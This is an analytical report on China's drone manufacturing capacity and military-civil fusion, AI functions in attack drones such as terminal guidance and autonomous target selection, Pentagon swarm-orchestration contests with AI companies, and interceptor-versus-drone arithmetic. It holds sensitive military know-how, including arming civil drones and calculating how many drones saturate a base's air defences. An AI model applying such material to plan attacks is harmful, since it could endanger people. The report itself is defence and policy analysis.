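A far larger figure in American debate is one billion armed drones a year. In *Factories First*, Feldmann and Keselman (2025) wrote that Chinese civilian manufacturers could retool in under a year and then produce that many without slowing the rest of the economy. The figure is their own calculation, not a Chinese plan or an intelligence estimate. Asia Times later repeated it, along with their claim that production would take under 1 per cent of existing capacity.

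If less than 1 per cent of capacity could make a billion drones, all of it could make more than 100 billion. The calculation must therefore refer to something much broader than drone factories, probably Chinese manufacturing in general. A billion drones a year would be about 180 times the civil output estimated above. With four motors per drone, they would need four billion motors, and at $400 per drone, they would cost $400 billion. That is more than China's entire military spending in 2024, which the Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), puts at $304 billion to $377 billion.

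The estimate is too high to be useful for planning, but China's capacity would be formidable even at one hundredth of that figure, or ten million drones a year. Zelensky claimed that rate for Ukraine in July 2026.

### Motors, magnets, batteries and electronics

Chinese parts go into other countries' drones too, so counting only finished Chinese drones understates China's importance. In July 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published details of the parts in a new Russian decoy and scout drone that can carry a warhead of up to 15 kilograms. All the parts were Chinese, according to TWZ's *New Russian Drone Made Completely Of Chinese Components*. Nearly half came from one company, CUAV Technology, including the flight controller, the small computer that keeps a drone stable and on course. A second drone of the same type had two parts of unknown origin.

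Chinese drone motors are hard to replace because they need strong magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. RUSI (2025), a British defence think tank, expects shortages of these materials to hold back drone production in NATO countries, since civilian industries compete for the same magnets. It says a coalition led by Britain and Latvia would find it very hard to give Ukraine a million drones without any Chinese parts. Beijing has already restricted exports of some drone parts, so it can slow its rivals' programmes as well as expand its own.

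Chinese firms are also "leaps and bounds" ahead of the rest of the world in making batteries, according to *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), from the American think tank FPRI. It says they are working to store more energy in the same weight, which would let a drone fly further or carry more fertiliser or explosives. Asia Times reports that Feldmann and Keselman think batteries and circuit boards would be the worst bottlenecks for American production. They are less worried about cameras, because American firms already make suitable ones for cars.

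China's advantage is smaller in larger aircraft. *我国低空装备产业发展现状与趋势展望* (2025), a survey of medium and large drones, air taxis and anti-drone equipment by the Chinese research institute 赛迪研究院, says the industry leads the world in some fields but still depends on others for core technologies. The Pentagon expects only gradual progress on Chinese aircraft engines. A country can dominate the market for small electric drones without being equally good at making the long-range ones that matter most in the Pacific.

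### Military-civil fusion and the low-altitude economy

Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government moves technology and resources between civilian organisations and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 put himself at the head of the commission that oversees it. The policy steers investment towards technologies with military uses and encourages companies, universities and laboratories to share their work with the military. In a war, mobilisation laws would also help the state use private companies' equipment.

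Singer and Van Oudenaren (2025), in *China's Burgeoning Drone Arsenal Shows Power of Civil-Military Fusion*, credit civil-military fusion with building up the civil drone industry. They expect that industry to let China use drones against Taiwan in unprecedented numbers and to give it a huge advantage in a long war. They are probably right about a long war, but they seem to give the policy too much credit for the industry's growth. DJI was founded in 2006 and grew mainly by selling camera drones to the public. Fusion better explains how the armed forces could use the industry than why the industry exists.

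A newer policy promotes the "low-altitude economy", meaning commercial flying close to the ground, such as deliveries, crop spraying, pipeline inspection and air taxis. The phrase entered the government's annual work report in 2024, according to KPMG's *低空经济的黄金时代* (2025), a guide for businesses. The five-year plan that began in 2026 lists it as a strategic emerging industry, according to *低空飞行器制造业白皮书（1.0）* (2025), a white paper from China's aeronautics society (中国航空学会). By the end of 2025, China had 46 service stations for low-altitude flights in 23 provinces and had overhauled its civil aviation law (Unmanned Airspace's *Drone flights in China rose nearly 70% in 2025 over 2024*).

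Local governments have taken up the policy eagerly. Liangping, a district of Chongqing in western China, calls itself the "Western Low-Altitude City" and offers 8,000 square kilometres of airspace for drone tests. Chongqing is a centre of car and motorcycle manufacturing, and the district wants drone makers to cut costs by using that industry's assembly methods and suppliers. "We are using automobile assembly lines to define drone production," a district official said, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dual-Use Sky Net* (2026).

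The same article presents this as preparation for making swarms in a major war, but attributes the idea only to unnamed "industry analysts". The official was talking about cost and speed. There is some military involvement, since a researcher from the commercial arm of a leading military drone maker spoke at a forum in Chongqing about the need for cargo drones in the mountains, which would be useful to villages and to soldiers on the Indian border.

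Local enthusiasm may also have produced more factories than the market needs. The research institute CCID (赛迪研究院) lists immature business models and a poor distribution of resources between regions among the industry's problems. If several provinces had half-empty drone plants, the more likely reason would be that local officials had all pursued the same fashionable industry. A foreign analyst might instead suspect that Beijing was keeping the plants in reserve for a war, and idle plants would be the easiest to convert if one came.

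### From a camera drone to a weapon

Attaching explosives to a civil drone is easy. *China's UAS Revolution Advances From Prototype to Practical Application*, written by the analysts Wood and Kite for the US Army, describes how China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) could do this with DJI's Mavic. One Mavic would find and follow a target, then pass the target's position to an armed Mavic or to a CH-901, a drone built to fly into its target. In April 2025, Chinese state television showed several units training with uncrewed equipment, including what appeared to be first-person-view (FPV) drones hitting targets with explosives.

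Going from a few armed drones to a useful force takes longer. The speeds below are rough judgements, based mainly on what happened in Ukraine.

| Step | Likely speed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a warhead | Days for one drone, many months for a million | Explosives and fuses come from arms factories, which car and camera plants can't replace |
| Resisting jamming | Months, and then again whenever the enemy adapts | A fix that works in the spring may fail by the autumn |
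| Securing the radio link | Months | Better radios are easy to buy, but connecting them to military networks is harder |
| Testing | Months | Civil test sites don't reproduce jamming, salt spray or an enemy shooting back |
| Training and organising units | Years | Pilots, repair teams and commanders have to learn to work together |

Russia needed about half a year to bring its jam-resistant fibre-optic drones into wide use. China might do this faster, since it makes so many of the parts. FPRI reports growing Chinese work on data links and on protection against spoofing, in which an enemy sends false navigation signals. But China is not at war, so its engineers can't learn from soldiers within days whether a change has worked in combat, as Russia's could.

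Testing matters because drones with good advertised specifications often fail, as many did in the first American Gauntlet. China also has a problem with dishonesty. According to the Department of War, one of the PLA's most senior generals complained in March 2024 about poor equipment and false reports to the military leadership. Investigators have since pursued corruption across most of China's defence industry. Defects in stockpiled military drones might go unnoticed until a war, whereas DJI's customers would soon notice a drone that didn't fly.

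Training is probably the slowest step. Russia built up its large drone forces over more than four years of full-scale war in Ukraine. ISW's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) describes the PLA's drone force as relatively small and specialised. To fight as Russia and Ukraine do, the PLA would have to train FPV pilots in large numbers and probably add companies of them to its existing brigades. China's civil drones flew 45.3 million hours in 2025, so it has plenty of people with basic skills, but civilian work such as spraying rice doesn't teach them to fly an FPV drone into a moving vehicle while the enemy jams the signal.

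Range limits what even a well-trained force could do with converted civil drones. Most of them can't cross the Taiwan Strait, so China would have to carry them on ships or larger aircraft, or wait to use them until its troops had landed. Hydrogen fuel cells could extend their range. One Shanghai company says hydrogen has raised the endurance of its rotary-wing drones from 30 minutes to 150, enough to work up to 100 kilometres away, but the strait is wider than that even at its narrowest point.

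### The reported order for a million drones

The best-known figure for Chinese military drone purchases is an order for about a million one-way attack drones. Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones* attributes it to an unnamed representative of Poly Technologies, a Chinese state-owned arms company. "We already have an order for almost a million drones for our government," the representative said, adding that the company was turning other customers away.

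The representative, as quoted in the article, doesn't say what kind of drones they were. Only the article's own text describes them as light "kamikaze" drones and gives a delivery date of 2026. It also says that the type and specifications remain undisclosed, and it cites no contract or other document. The representative may have been telling the truth, but someone selling weapons has an obvious reason to exaggerate how much business the company has.

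Later accounts left out these weaknesses. By October 2025, the drone news site DroneXL (2025) stated as fact that China "is ordering a million kamikaze drones for delivery by 2026". The article argued that the Pentagon should move faster, and the million drones made that case sound more urgent. These accounts repeat a single conversation, so they are not independent evidence of the order.

Chinese industry could plausibly fill the order. A million small drones would be less than a fifth of China's estimated annual civil output, and at $1,000 each they would cost a billion dollars, well under 1 per cent of Chinese military spending. However, nobody has publicly shown that Poly Technologies delivered them. Delivery on that scale should have left signs in training, but in June 2026 ISW judged that the PLA would still have to change its purchasing priorities significantly to produce drones on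 the scale seen in Ukraine. This is fairly strong evidence that a million FPV drones had not reached Chinese units by then, though some could have been in storage.

The order for a million drones, if real, equals only about three months of Ukraine's output in 2025. China could save these drones for the opening weeks of a war, when they would matter most, but it would need its civil factories to make more soon afterwards.

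The evidence is better for some less famous programmes. According to a Reuters report cited by ISW, China has converted more than 200 old J-6 fighter jets into one-way attack drones with automatic flight controls. These are far fewer than a million, but a jet can cross the Taiwan Strait and would force Taiwan to use up air-defence missiles. ISW expects China to use masses of drones to exhaust air defences before its more accurate missiles arrive. The PLA is also testing launchers for drone swarms.

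The state-owned Chengdu company behind the larger Wing Loong drones, 中无人机, also reported revenue of about 3 billion yuan (roughly $420 million) in its preliminary results, *2025 年度业绩快报公告* (2026), 340 per cent more than in 2024. Higher sales don't necessarily mean a Chinese build-up, because China has sold Wing Loong drones and similar models to at least ten countries, including Algeria, Pakistan and Serbia. These drones are also expensive and built to survive many missions, so higher sales are poor evidence that China is turning to cheap, mass-produced drones.

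### What the Pentagon's annual report says

The Pentagon's report for 2025 puts much less emphasis on cheap drones than claims of a million or a billion drones would suggest. Its executive summary warns of China's nuclear, naval, long-range strike, cyber and space forces but doesn't mention drones. The section on the drone and aircraft industry focuses on large, advanced models, such as the Scorpion B, which has a reported range of 8,500 kilometres. It gives no production figure for small drones and doesn't mention the Poly Technologies order.

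This silence is only weak evidence that the order was false. The report mostly covers events in 2024, and intelligence agencies may know things they don't publish. But the Pentagon was asking Congress for billions of dollars for its own drones, so it had a good reason to publicise proof of a million Chinese ones.

The Pentagon report and ISW agree that the PLA is studying the war in Ukraine and using more drones in exercises. The Pentagon emphasises corruption and lack of combat experience, while ISW thinks Chinese officers are too attached to the sophisticated drones and swarms they were planning before the war. Xi's purges make it risky for officers to question the official line. ISW admits that the Chinese approach may turn out to be better than Ukraine's.

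### Capacity without a decision

China would have an enormous drone industry even if its leaders had no interest in Taiwan, because farmers save labour by spraying crops from the air, film-makers want aerial shots, and local officials want factories. A rival therefore can't infer a plan for military superiority from this manufacturing capacity. But it can't ignore the capacity either, because a government with peaceful aims today could change its mind and would already have the factories.

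It would also be expensive for China to reassure other countries about its capacity to make drones, because it could give up that capacity only by closing a profitable industry. American officials have begun to treat some of the companies themselves as suspect. The Taiwanese briefing *國際AI無人機政策產業發展趨勢* (温, 李 and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Pentagon added two makers of civil drones, Autel and JOUAV, to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025.

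FPRI argues that data from China's civil drone industry can help reveal the Communist Party's vision for its armed forces. The data are useful for judging what China could build, but less useful for judging what it intends, because most of the technology has good civilian uses. Longer-lasting batteries benefit any drone, so progress in them is almost no evidence of military intentions. A stealth coating is stronger evidence, because civilian drones have little need to hide from radar.

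The most informative signs are therefore those that civil demand can't explain. They would include a surge in orders for small warheads and fuses, new depots for armed drones near the coast facing Taiwan, and the FPV companies that ISW has told analysts to watch for. Satellite images might show the depots, and large-scale training would be hard to keep off Chinese social media, but warhead orders would be easier to hide.

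Unlike these signs, the drones' range would help distinguish preparation for a war over Taiwan from a bid for general dominance. Converted camera drones could support an invasion or a long war on the island, which is reason enough for Taiwan and the United States to treat the industry as a potential theatre threat. They could not reach American missile silos or find submarines, and a Chinese programme to build drones that could would not show up in DJI's sales figures.

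## What the AI in these drones does, and how far it depends on frontier models

American policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Ukraine has no legal definition, and Ukrainians often call any drone "autonomous", according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the American think tank CSIS. An analyst who took Ukrainian press releases literally would therefore count far more autonomous weapons than meet the American definition.

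The table lists the main functions, from the least autonomous to the most.

| Function | Software and chip | Status in late 2026 | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised flight | Fixed rules on a simple flight controller | Standard in war | Where to fly and what to hit |
| Navigation without satellites | Position-finding software on a small onboard computer | Used in war | The destination and the target |
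| Target recognition | A small vision model on a cheap chip | Used in war | Whether to attack what the software has found |
| Terminal guidance | Tracking software on a similar chip | Used in war, on a large scale since 2025 | The target, before the drone locks on |
| Target selection | Recognition and tracking software, on a small but more capable computer | A few reported cases in war | Where to send the drone and what it may attack |
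| Coordination within a swarm | Task-sharing software on each drone, with radio links between them | Large demonstrations, no proven use in war | The mission, and possibly each attack |
| Planning for many units | Potentially a general-purpose model on servers | A Pentagon contest for drone fleets; some reported use at headquarters | The aims, the limits and, officially, the use of force |

### From steady flight to recognising a tank

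The pilot of a small four-rotor drone makes all the important decisions, but the drone needs constant corrections to stay in the air. Its flight controller makes these by reading motion sensors and adjusting the motors many times a second. It follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning.

Drones usually navigate by satellite signals, which both armies in Ukraine jam or falsify. Software can instead estimate a drone's position, for example by comparing its camera's view of the ground with stored images. Some Cold War cruise missiles already navigated by the terrain below them, so the main novelty is doing it cheaply. AI now helps drones and missiles navigate and correct their routes under jamming but can't fully replace the operator, according to UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, published in September 2026.

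Target recognition relies on a vision model, a program trained on many example pictures to pick out certain objects in a camera image. Ukrainian firms train small models on small sets of pictures, often starting from free published software. These models run on inexpensive chips, and engineers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. CSIS reports that the range at which they recognise a target grew from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions.

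Combat video may be harder to obtain than chips. The drone writer David Hambling told Forces News that Ukraine had about two million hours (228 years) of drone footage in 2024, and that Russia has nothing like Ukraine's cloud storage for such material. China can buy or make all the chips it needs for small vision models, but it isn't fighting a war that would give it combat footage of its own.

### Terminal guidance

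Terminal guidance usually takes over for the last several hundred metres, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*. Jamming usually gets worse near the target, and a low-flying drone often loses its signal behind trees or buildings, so the pilot most needs help there. Russia has the same function. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russian developers announced in May 2025 that they had begun serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that completes the strike after its operator picks the target.

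In 2024 Ukraine's forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million that CSIS says the country built that year. The share has almost certainly grown since. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range FPV drones got AI targeting on a large scale in 2025. In the spring of 2026, fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones with AI targeting began hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres behind the front. Ukraine's announced production totals don't separate drones with terminal guidance from the rest, so they don't show the current share.

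Ukrainian officers and manufacturers told CSIS that autonomous navigation, including the final approach, raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so a unit might need one or two drones for each target instead of eight or nine. CSIS summarises this as a three- to fourfold improvement, which is at the low end of what the percentages imply. The gain would be smaller still if, as OSW estimates, 20 to 40 per cent of ordinary FPV strikes succeed. The CSIS figures also count a hit within a "reasonable radius" as a success, and some come from companies that sell the software.

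Ukraine's totals for 2025 suggest that the improvement had not yet reached most of the force. If most FPV drones had succeeded 70 per cent of the time, Ukraine would have needed about 1.5 for each target struck, but it received about 3.7. Either most of the drones lacked the software, or the software did less well in combat than its makers claim.

AI has also played only a small part in shooting down Russian long-range drones. Russia makes several hundred Shahed-type drones a day, but a New York Times report reposted by the blogger JL (2026) cited "dozens" of AI-assisted strikes on them between November 2025 and June 2026.

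Many units avoid jamming without AI by using drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But the cable limits how far a drone can fly, and each drone still needs a skilled pilot.

For other countries, the most important effect of autonomy may be that it reduces the need for skilled pilots. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Training FPV pilots is one of the main obstacles to turning China's civil industry into a large drone force, and terminal guidance would reduce that obstacle.

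### When software selects the target

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Investigators who examined the wreckage concluded that the drone had selected its own target, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found unencrypted object-recognition software and a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and similar machines.

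Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, calls the drone "fully autonomous". The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), another summary, adds that operators had directed the drone before its AI took over. A person therefore probably chose the area it searched, but not the target it hit. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko's *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reported that Russia was using AI-guided Molniyas there in large numbers. Russia may have been running a large trial over one city, but one piece of wreckage can't show how many of the other drones could select targets.

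Ukraine may have done something similar in 2024. The drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces released ten quadcopters near Bakhmut that year with no video link and no human oversight. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Pilots who later flew over the area found that the drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. If his account is complete, the ten drones made about three hits, no better than ordinary FPV pilots manage.

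Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* notes that Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence that fully autonomous weapons have killed soldiers. Ukraine's defence ministry now prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages. This rule limits how the armed forces use drones more than what the technology can do. LB.ua reports that Ukraine's Bumblebee drones can find, lock on to and hit a target with or without a pilot.

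Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a "human in the loop" is an illusion, because operators will almost always defer to a fast machine that seems more reliable than they are. This objection is weak for terminal guidance, where the pilot finds the target and the software only follows it, but much stronger where software proposes targets faster than anyone can examine them, as a large swarm might.

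### Swarms on television and swarms in war

In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. People steered all the machines by remote control, so the attack was not autonomous. A few months later, CSIS judged that Ukraine's work on swarms was at the stage of small experiments.

China has shown much larger swarms. Chinese state television broadcast a test in which one soldier directed more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles at once. The National University of Defence Technology, which belongs to the armed forces, developed the software. Each drone could switch between scouting, acting as a decoy and attacking, and the drones divided these tasks among themselves. A researcher on the project said the drones could still plan their own routes and search an area together when jamming interfered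 with them.

DroneXL, which is usually quick to warn about Chinese drones, was sceptical of some of this. The soldier set goals and watched the results rather than flying the drones, and could not have taken control of 200 drones if the software had failed. No enemy was shooting at the drones, and DroneXL thought the test almost certainly took place in clear weather over mapped ground.

On 25 March 2026, state television showed a second system, Atlas, from start to finish for the first time. It consists of a launch vehicle called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. So most parts of a usable weapon exist, including a way to carry and launch the drones. The broadcast can't establish how Atlas would perform against jamming and air defences.

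CETC, a Chinese state-owned electronics group that works on swarms, makes the same distinction. In September 2026 it published an article warning that many people are too easily impressed by hundreds of drones flying together. The article proposed five tests of whether a swarm would be effective in battle. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarises them.

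| CETC's test | What CETC says China can do | What CETC says is unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of identical drones recover from losses and jamming | Mixed swarms under heavy jamming |
| Awareness of surroundings | Drones combine what they detect and see through camouflage | Finding small targets in cluttered areas |
| Planning and decisions | Large formations plan routes and divide up tasks | Inventing new tactics against an opponent |
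| Carrying out the mission | A full cycle of scouting, striking and assessing the damage | Working with ground vehicles, ships and other services |
| Learning | Software improves through simulated contests | Learning by itself during operations |

CETC argues that a swarm is fit for intense combat only when it makes progress on all five together. The 200-drone test is good evidence of planning and some evidence of survivability, while Atlas is mostly evidence about carrying out a mission. Neither is proof of use in war. CETC has an interest in making Chinese swarms sound advanced, so the gaps it lists are more believable than the successes, although it could also benefit from listing gaps if that helps it get research money.

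Some of these gaps are old. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) examines 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 in which officers, engineers and academics discussed obstacles to military AI. They cited unreliable AI, poor data, weak sensors, inadequate testing, and the difficulty of keeping communications working in a major war. CETC's article four years later still calls for more realistic testing and better resistance to jamming, and criticizes overlapping projects and hype.

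### The American problem of mixed fleets

The US Navy has tested swarms for more than a decade, but on a small scale. Its SWARM event used about a dozen boats in simple manoeuvres, and the manoeuvres in its LOCUST event were scripted, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026).

Replicator struggled to obtain software for a harder task, directing drones and boats from many manufacturers. In a test off California in the summer of 2025, a software fault caused two uncrewed boats to collide. The Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which was also supplying software for Replicator, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*. DroneXL adds that target-recognition software on uncrewed boats failed during military drills.

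This doesn't prove that American software is worse than Chinese software, because one university directing 200 similar drones controls every part of the system, while the Pentagon was trying to connect machines from competing companies. CETC also lists mixed swarms as unfinished work in China, so both countries seem to be stuck on the same problem. The main difference in the public record is that newspapers report American failures but rarely Chinese ones.

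DAWG, Replicator's successor, has focused more on software that can run on any cheap airframe. It chose Hivemind, a piloting program from Shield AI, for an American one-way attack drone called LUCAS. Defense One reports growing worry in Congress about the Pentagon's rule that people must exercise "appropriate levels" of judgement over the use of force. Its May 2026 commentary argues that no one could judge every target when thousands of machines attack at once. A commander could still approve an area and a type of target in advance, but that is much closer to what Russia's operators apparently did in Zaporizhzhia than most American officials would like.

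### The Pentagon's contest for commanding swarms

On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), DAWG and the Navy opened a contest for an "orchestrator", software that would turn a commander's spoken, typed or touch-screen orders into instructions for a fleet of drones. According to the official terms in *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the prizes could total $100 million, and the Pentagon expected to make several awards. Companies had until 25 January to apply and were eliminated if they failed any of the increasingly difficult rounds that followed. According to NextGen Defense, the software must also combine data from the whole fleet and stay within limits set by the operator.

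Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of DAWG, called the human "the ethical decision maker" who must understand what the system is doing and why. The later stages of the drone swarm contest go well beyond transcribing speech to include "target-related awareness and sharing" and eventually "launch to termination", according to *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV.

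Several leading AI companies took part:

- SpaceX and xAI, both Elon Musk's companies, submitted a successful joint proposal and were reportedly working on the whole project.
- OpenAI was a partner in two successful bids from defence companies. Its role in the bid led by Applied Intuition was to turn voice commands into digital instructions. It was not to operate the drones, connect weapons or select targets, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.
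- Google's proposal also succeeded, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, as Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports.
- Anthropic proposed using its model Claude to translate a commander's orders and coordinate the fleet, without selecting targets. The Pentagon did not choose its bid.

Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon because it wanted guarantees that the armed forces would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused, and Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered its contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

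The contest was supposed to last six months. On 19 November, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon said it would publish the results when the contest was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). In the same statement, the Pentagon said it would use cheap drones "in mass" to deter adversaries and that the software would turn separate machines into a single force. A Chinese reader would learn from this that the United States wants to command large mixed swarms, but not whether any company has done so.

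### Small models and frontier models

The vision model on an attack drone has little in common with a frontier model like Claude. It does one narrow job many times a second, on a cheap chip that the explosion will destroy. A frontier model can interpret an order, compare plans and write software, but it needs far more computing power than an expendable drone can carry. The drone could use it only by radio, and jamming would cut that link just when it was needed. A smaller language model might fit on a larger drone, but it would not be a frontier model.

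Drones with terminal guidance do not need frontier models to hit their targets. Ukraine built that function with small teams, free software and combat video, and Russia apparently put target selection on a computer sold for robots. A country far behind in frontier AI can therefore field very good attack drones. Sabotaging a rival's largest data centres, as MAIM proposes, would barely affect the drones it already had. A superintelligence project would also be slowed little by the bombing of drone factories.

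Frontier models matter more at headquarters than in the drones themselves. US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" during strikes on Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). "Target identification" could mean anything from summarising reports to proposing what to bomb, so it is unclear how much Claude contributed. Even a modest contribution would be useful to an army with many drones. For example, a force with 10,000 drones that can plan for only 500 at a time would gain more from better planning than from more drones.

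Several American officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should translate commands and not control how the drones behave. That separation may be hard to maintain. An order such as "keep the enemy off that road" doesn't specify which vehicles to attack, how many drones to send or when to stop. A model that translates the order into specific instructions has to supply some of these details, even if other software steers the drones.

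Frontier models could also improve drones indirectly, by helping engineers write code, design airframes and run simulations. Engineers everywhere are likely to use general-purpose models in these ways, so this alone is poor evidence of a bid for dominance. It would be alarming if AI systems did the research by themselves, which is the case Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter.

Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*, has a direct interest in drones because his company, Swift Beat, makes the Bumblebee. That doesn't make the argument for tolerating drone competition wrong, and Schmidt probably understands these weapons better than most people who write about deterrence. But a Russian official who knew of the connection would have a reason to distrust the claim that AI drones are ordinary weapons.

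### What a rival can see from outside

The features below would help a government tell a drone programme from a bid for superiority through AI, though the most important are mostly the hardest to observe.

| Feature | Can outsiders see it? | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers of short-range drones with terminal guidance | Largely, from contracts, videos and wreckage | An ordinary drone programme |
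| One operator directing many drones | Only when the owner shows it or rivals watch an exercise | Progress towards swarms |
| Recognition software trained on missile launchers or submarines | Rarely | A possible threat to nuclear forces |
| General-purpose models connected to the command of attack drones | Partly, in countries with public contracts | A direct link to frontier AI |
| Very large data centres | The buildings, but not the work inside | A frontier AI project, perhaps unrelated to drones |
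| AI systems carrying out weapons research by themselves | Hardly at all | A possible bid for decisive superiority |

The code in the Molniya's wreckage was readable, so investigators could learn what its makers had trained it to look for. A list of trucks and fuel tanks would point to an ordinary war, while a list of mobile missile launchers would be much more worrying. But Ukraine encrypts its drone software, which CSIS thinks slows copying considerably, and Russia will presumably learn to do the same. China and the United States are not fighting each other, so neither has much of the other's wreckage to study.

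A drone's behaviour in flight is a less reliable sign. A drone that continues its attack through heavy jamming, or gives off no radio signal, may have terminal guidance or may be trailing a fibre-optic cable. Observers can count operators during an exercise, but they can't tell whether the drones would still cooperate after losing half their number.

A rival also can't see whether the software requires a person's approval before each attack, or whether the operator seriously considers each request. The best clue that a country has an automated laboratory might be advances in several unrelated weapons, each faster than its known number of engineers could achieve. By the time that pattern was clear, though, the country might already have the lead that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

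## Models, wargames and experiments: would drone mass be decisive, and does it escalate crises?

Defence planners rely on calculations and wargames to estimate what a rival's drones could do in a war. In a wargame, people play commanders or governments and decide how to act in a fictional conflict. Analysts have used these games to study whether large numbers of drones would decide a war over Taiwan, and whether drones make crises more dangerous.

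### How many drones get through

Suppose an air base has 100 interceptor missiles, each with an 80 per cent chance of hitting a drone. The defenders have time for two shots at each drone and fire the second only if the first misses. If 50 drones attack, the first shots destroy 40, the second destroy eight of the remaining ten, and two get through. If 200 attack, the base runs out of missiles after destroying about 80, so about 120 get through. If 1,000 attack, the missiles still destroy only about 80.

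American troops have at times fired interceptors costing millions of dollars at drones worth roughly $50,000, according to CUAS Hub's *Think Tank Warns US Is Unprepared for Mass Drone Threats*. If a missile costs $2 million and one shot in five misses, the base spends $2.5 million on average for each drone it destroys, a cost-exchange ratio of 50.

Now suppose the base also buys 2,000 interceptor drones. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell 2026), a proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a price of $15,000 for one model that has shot down thousands of Russia's Shahed-type drones. At that price they would cost $30 million, compared with $200 million for the missiles. Assume each has only a 50 per cent chance of hitting, and the defenders again have time for two shots.

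| Drones attacking | Get past the missiles alone | Get past the interceptor drones alone | Get past both, with interceptor drones firing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 12 or 13 | 0 or 1 |
| 200 | 120 | 50 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 920 | 250 | 170 |
| Cost-exchange ratio | 50 | 0.6 | About 13 in the smaller raids, 5 in the largest |

With missiles alone, the ratio is 50 in every raid, while the number of drones that get through rises from two to 920. A government can use the ratio to judge how fast it is spending money, but not whether the base will survive.

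Expensive missiles can also be worth buying. Against 50 drones, they stop about ten more than the interceptor drones do, and each of those ten costs about $11 million extra to stop. That is worth paying if each would have destroyed an $80 million fighter.

The results depend heavily on the assumed hit rate. If the interceptor drones hit 70 per cent of the time, two shots at each attacker would stop 91 per cent of them, and only 90 of the 1,000 would get through instead of 250. That is close to the 90 per cent success rate that Zelensky claimed for Ukraine's interceptors. But Ukraine fights most raids over several hours and a large area. If the crews at one base could launch only 200 interceptors before the drones arrived, 900 of the 1,000 would get through at the original hit rate, hardly better than with missiles.

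Real defences have missed drones even when very few attacked. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, describe attacks on three American bases in Iraq and Syria on 17 and 18 October 2023. Of the five drones they mention, the defenders stopped three, and the other two injured American troops. Five drones are too few to give a reliable rate, and American forces stopped most of the attacks that followed. Pettyjohn and Campbell also complain that the Pentagon tests new defences against unrealistic copies of enemy drones, which makes it overconfident in those defences. Hit rates from such tests are probably too high to use in calculations like these.

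Cheaper attacking drones would change the cost comparison again. Against a $3,000 drone like those the Pentagon is buying, the $15,000 interceptor has a cost ratio of 10 instead of 0.6. Pettyjohn and Campbell therefore want the Pentagon to develop high-power microwave weapons, which damage electronics without using up interceptors. They consider these the best technology for stopping swarms. If the weapons work well in combat, the number of attacking drones will matter much less than it does in the table.

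### Hughes's salvo equation

A defence that is close to its limit can collapse when the attacker adds only a few more weapons. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer and analyst, captured this in an equation for ships firing missiles at each other:

Ships disabled = (accurate weapons fired − weapons the defenders can stop) ÷ hits needed to disable one ship

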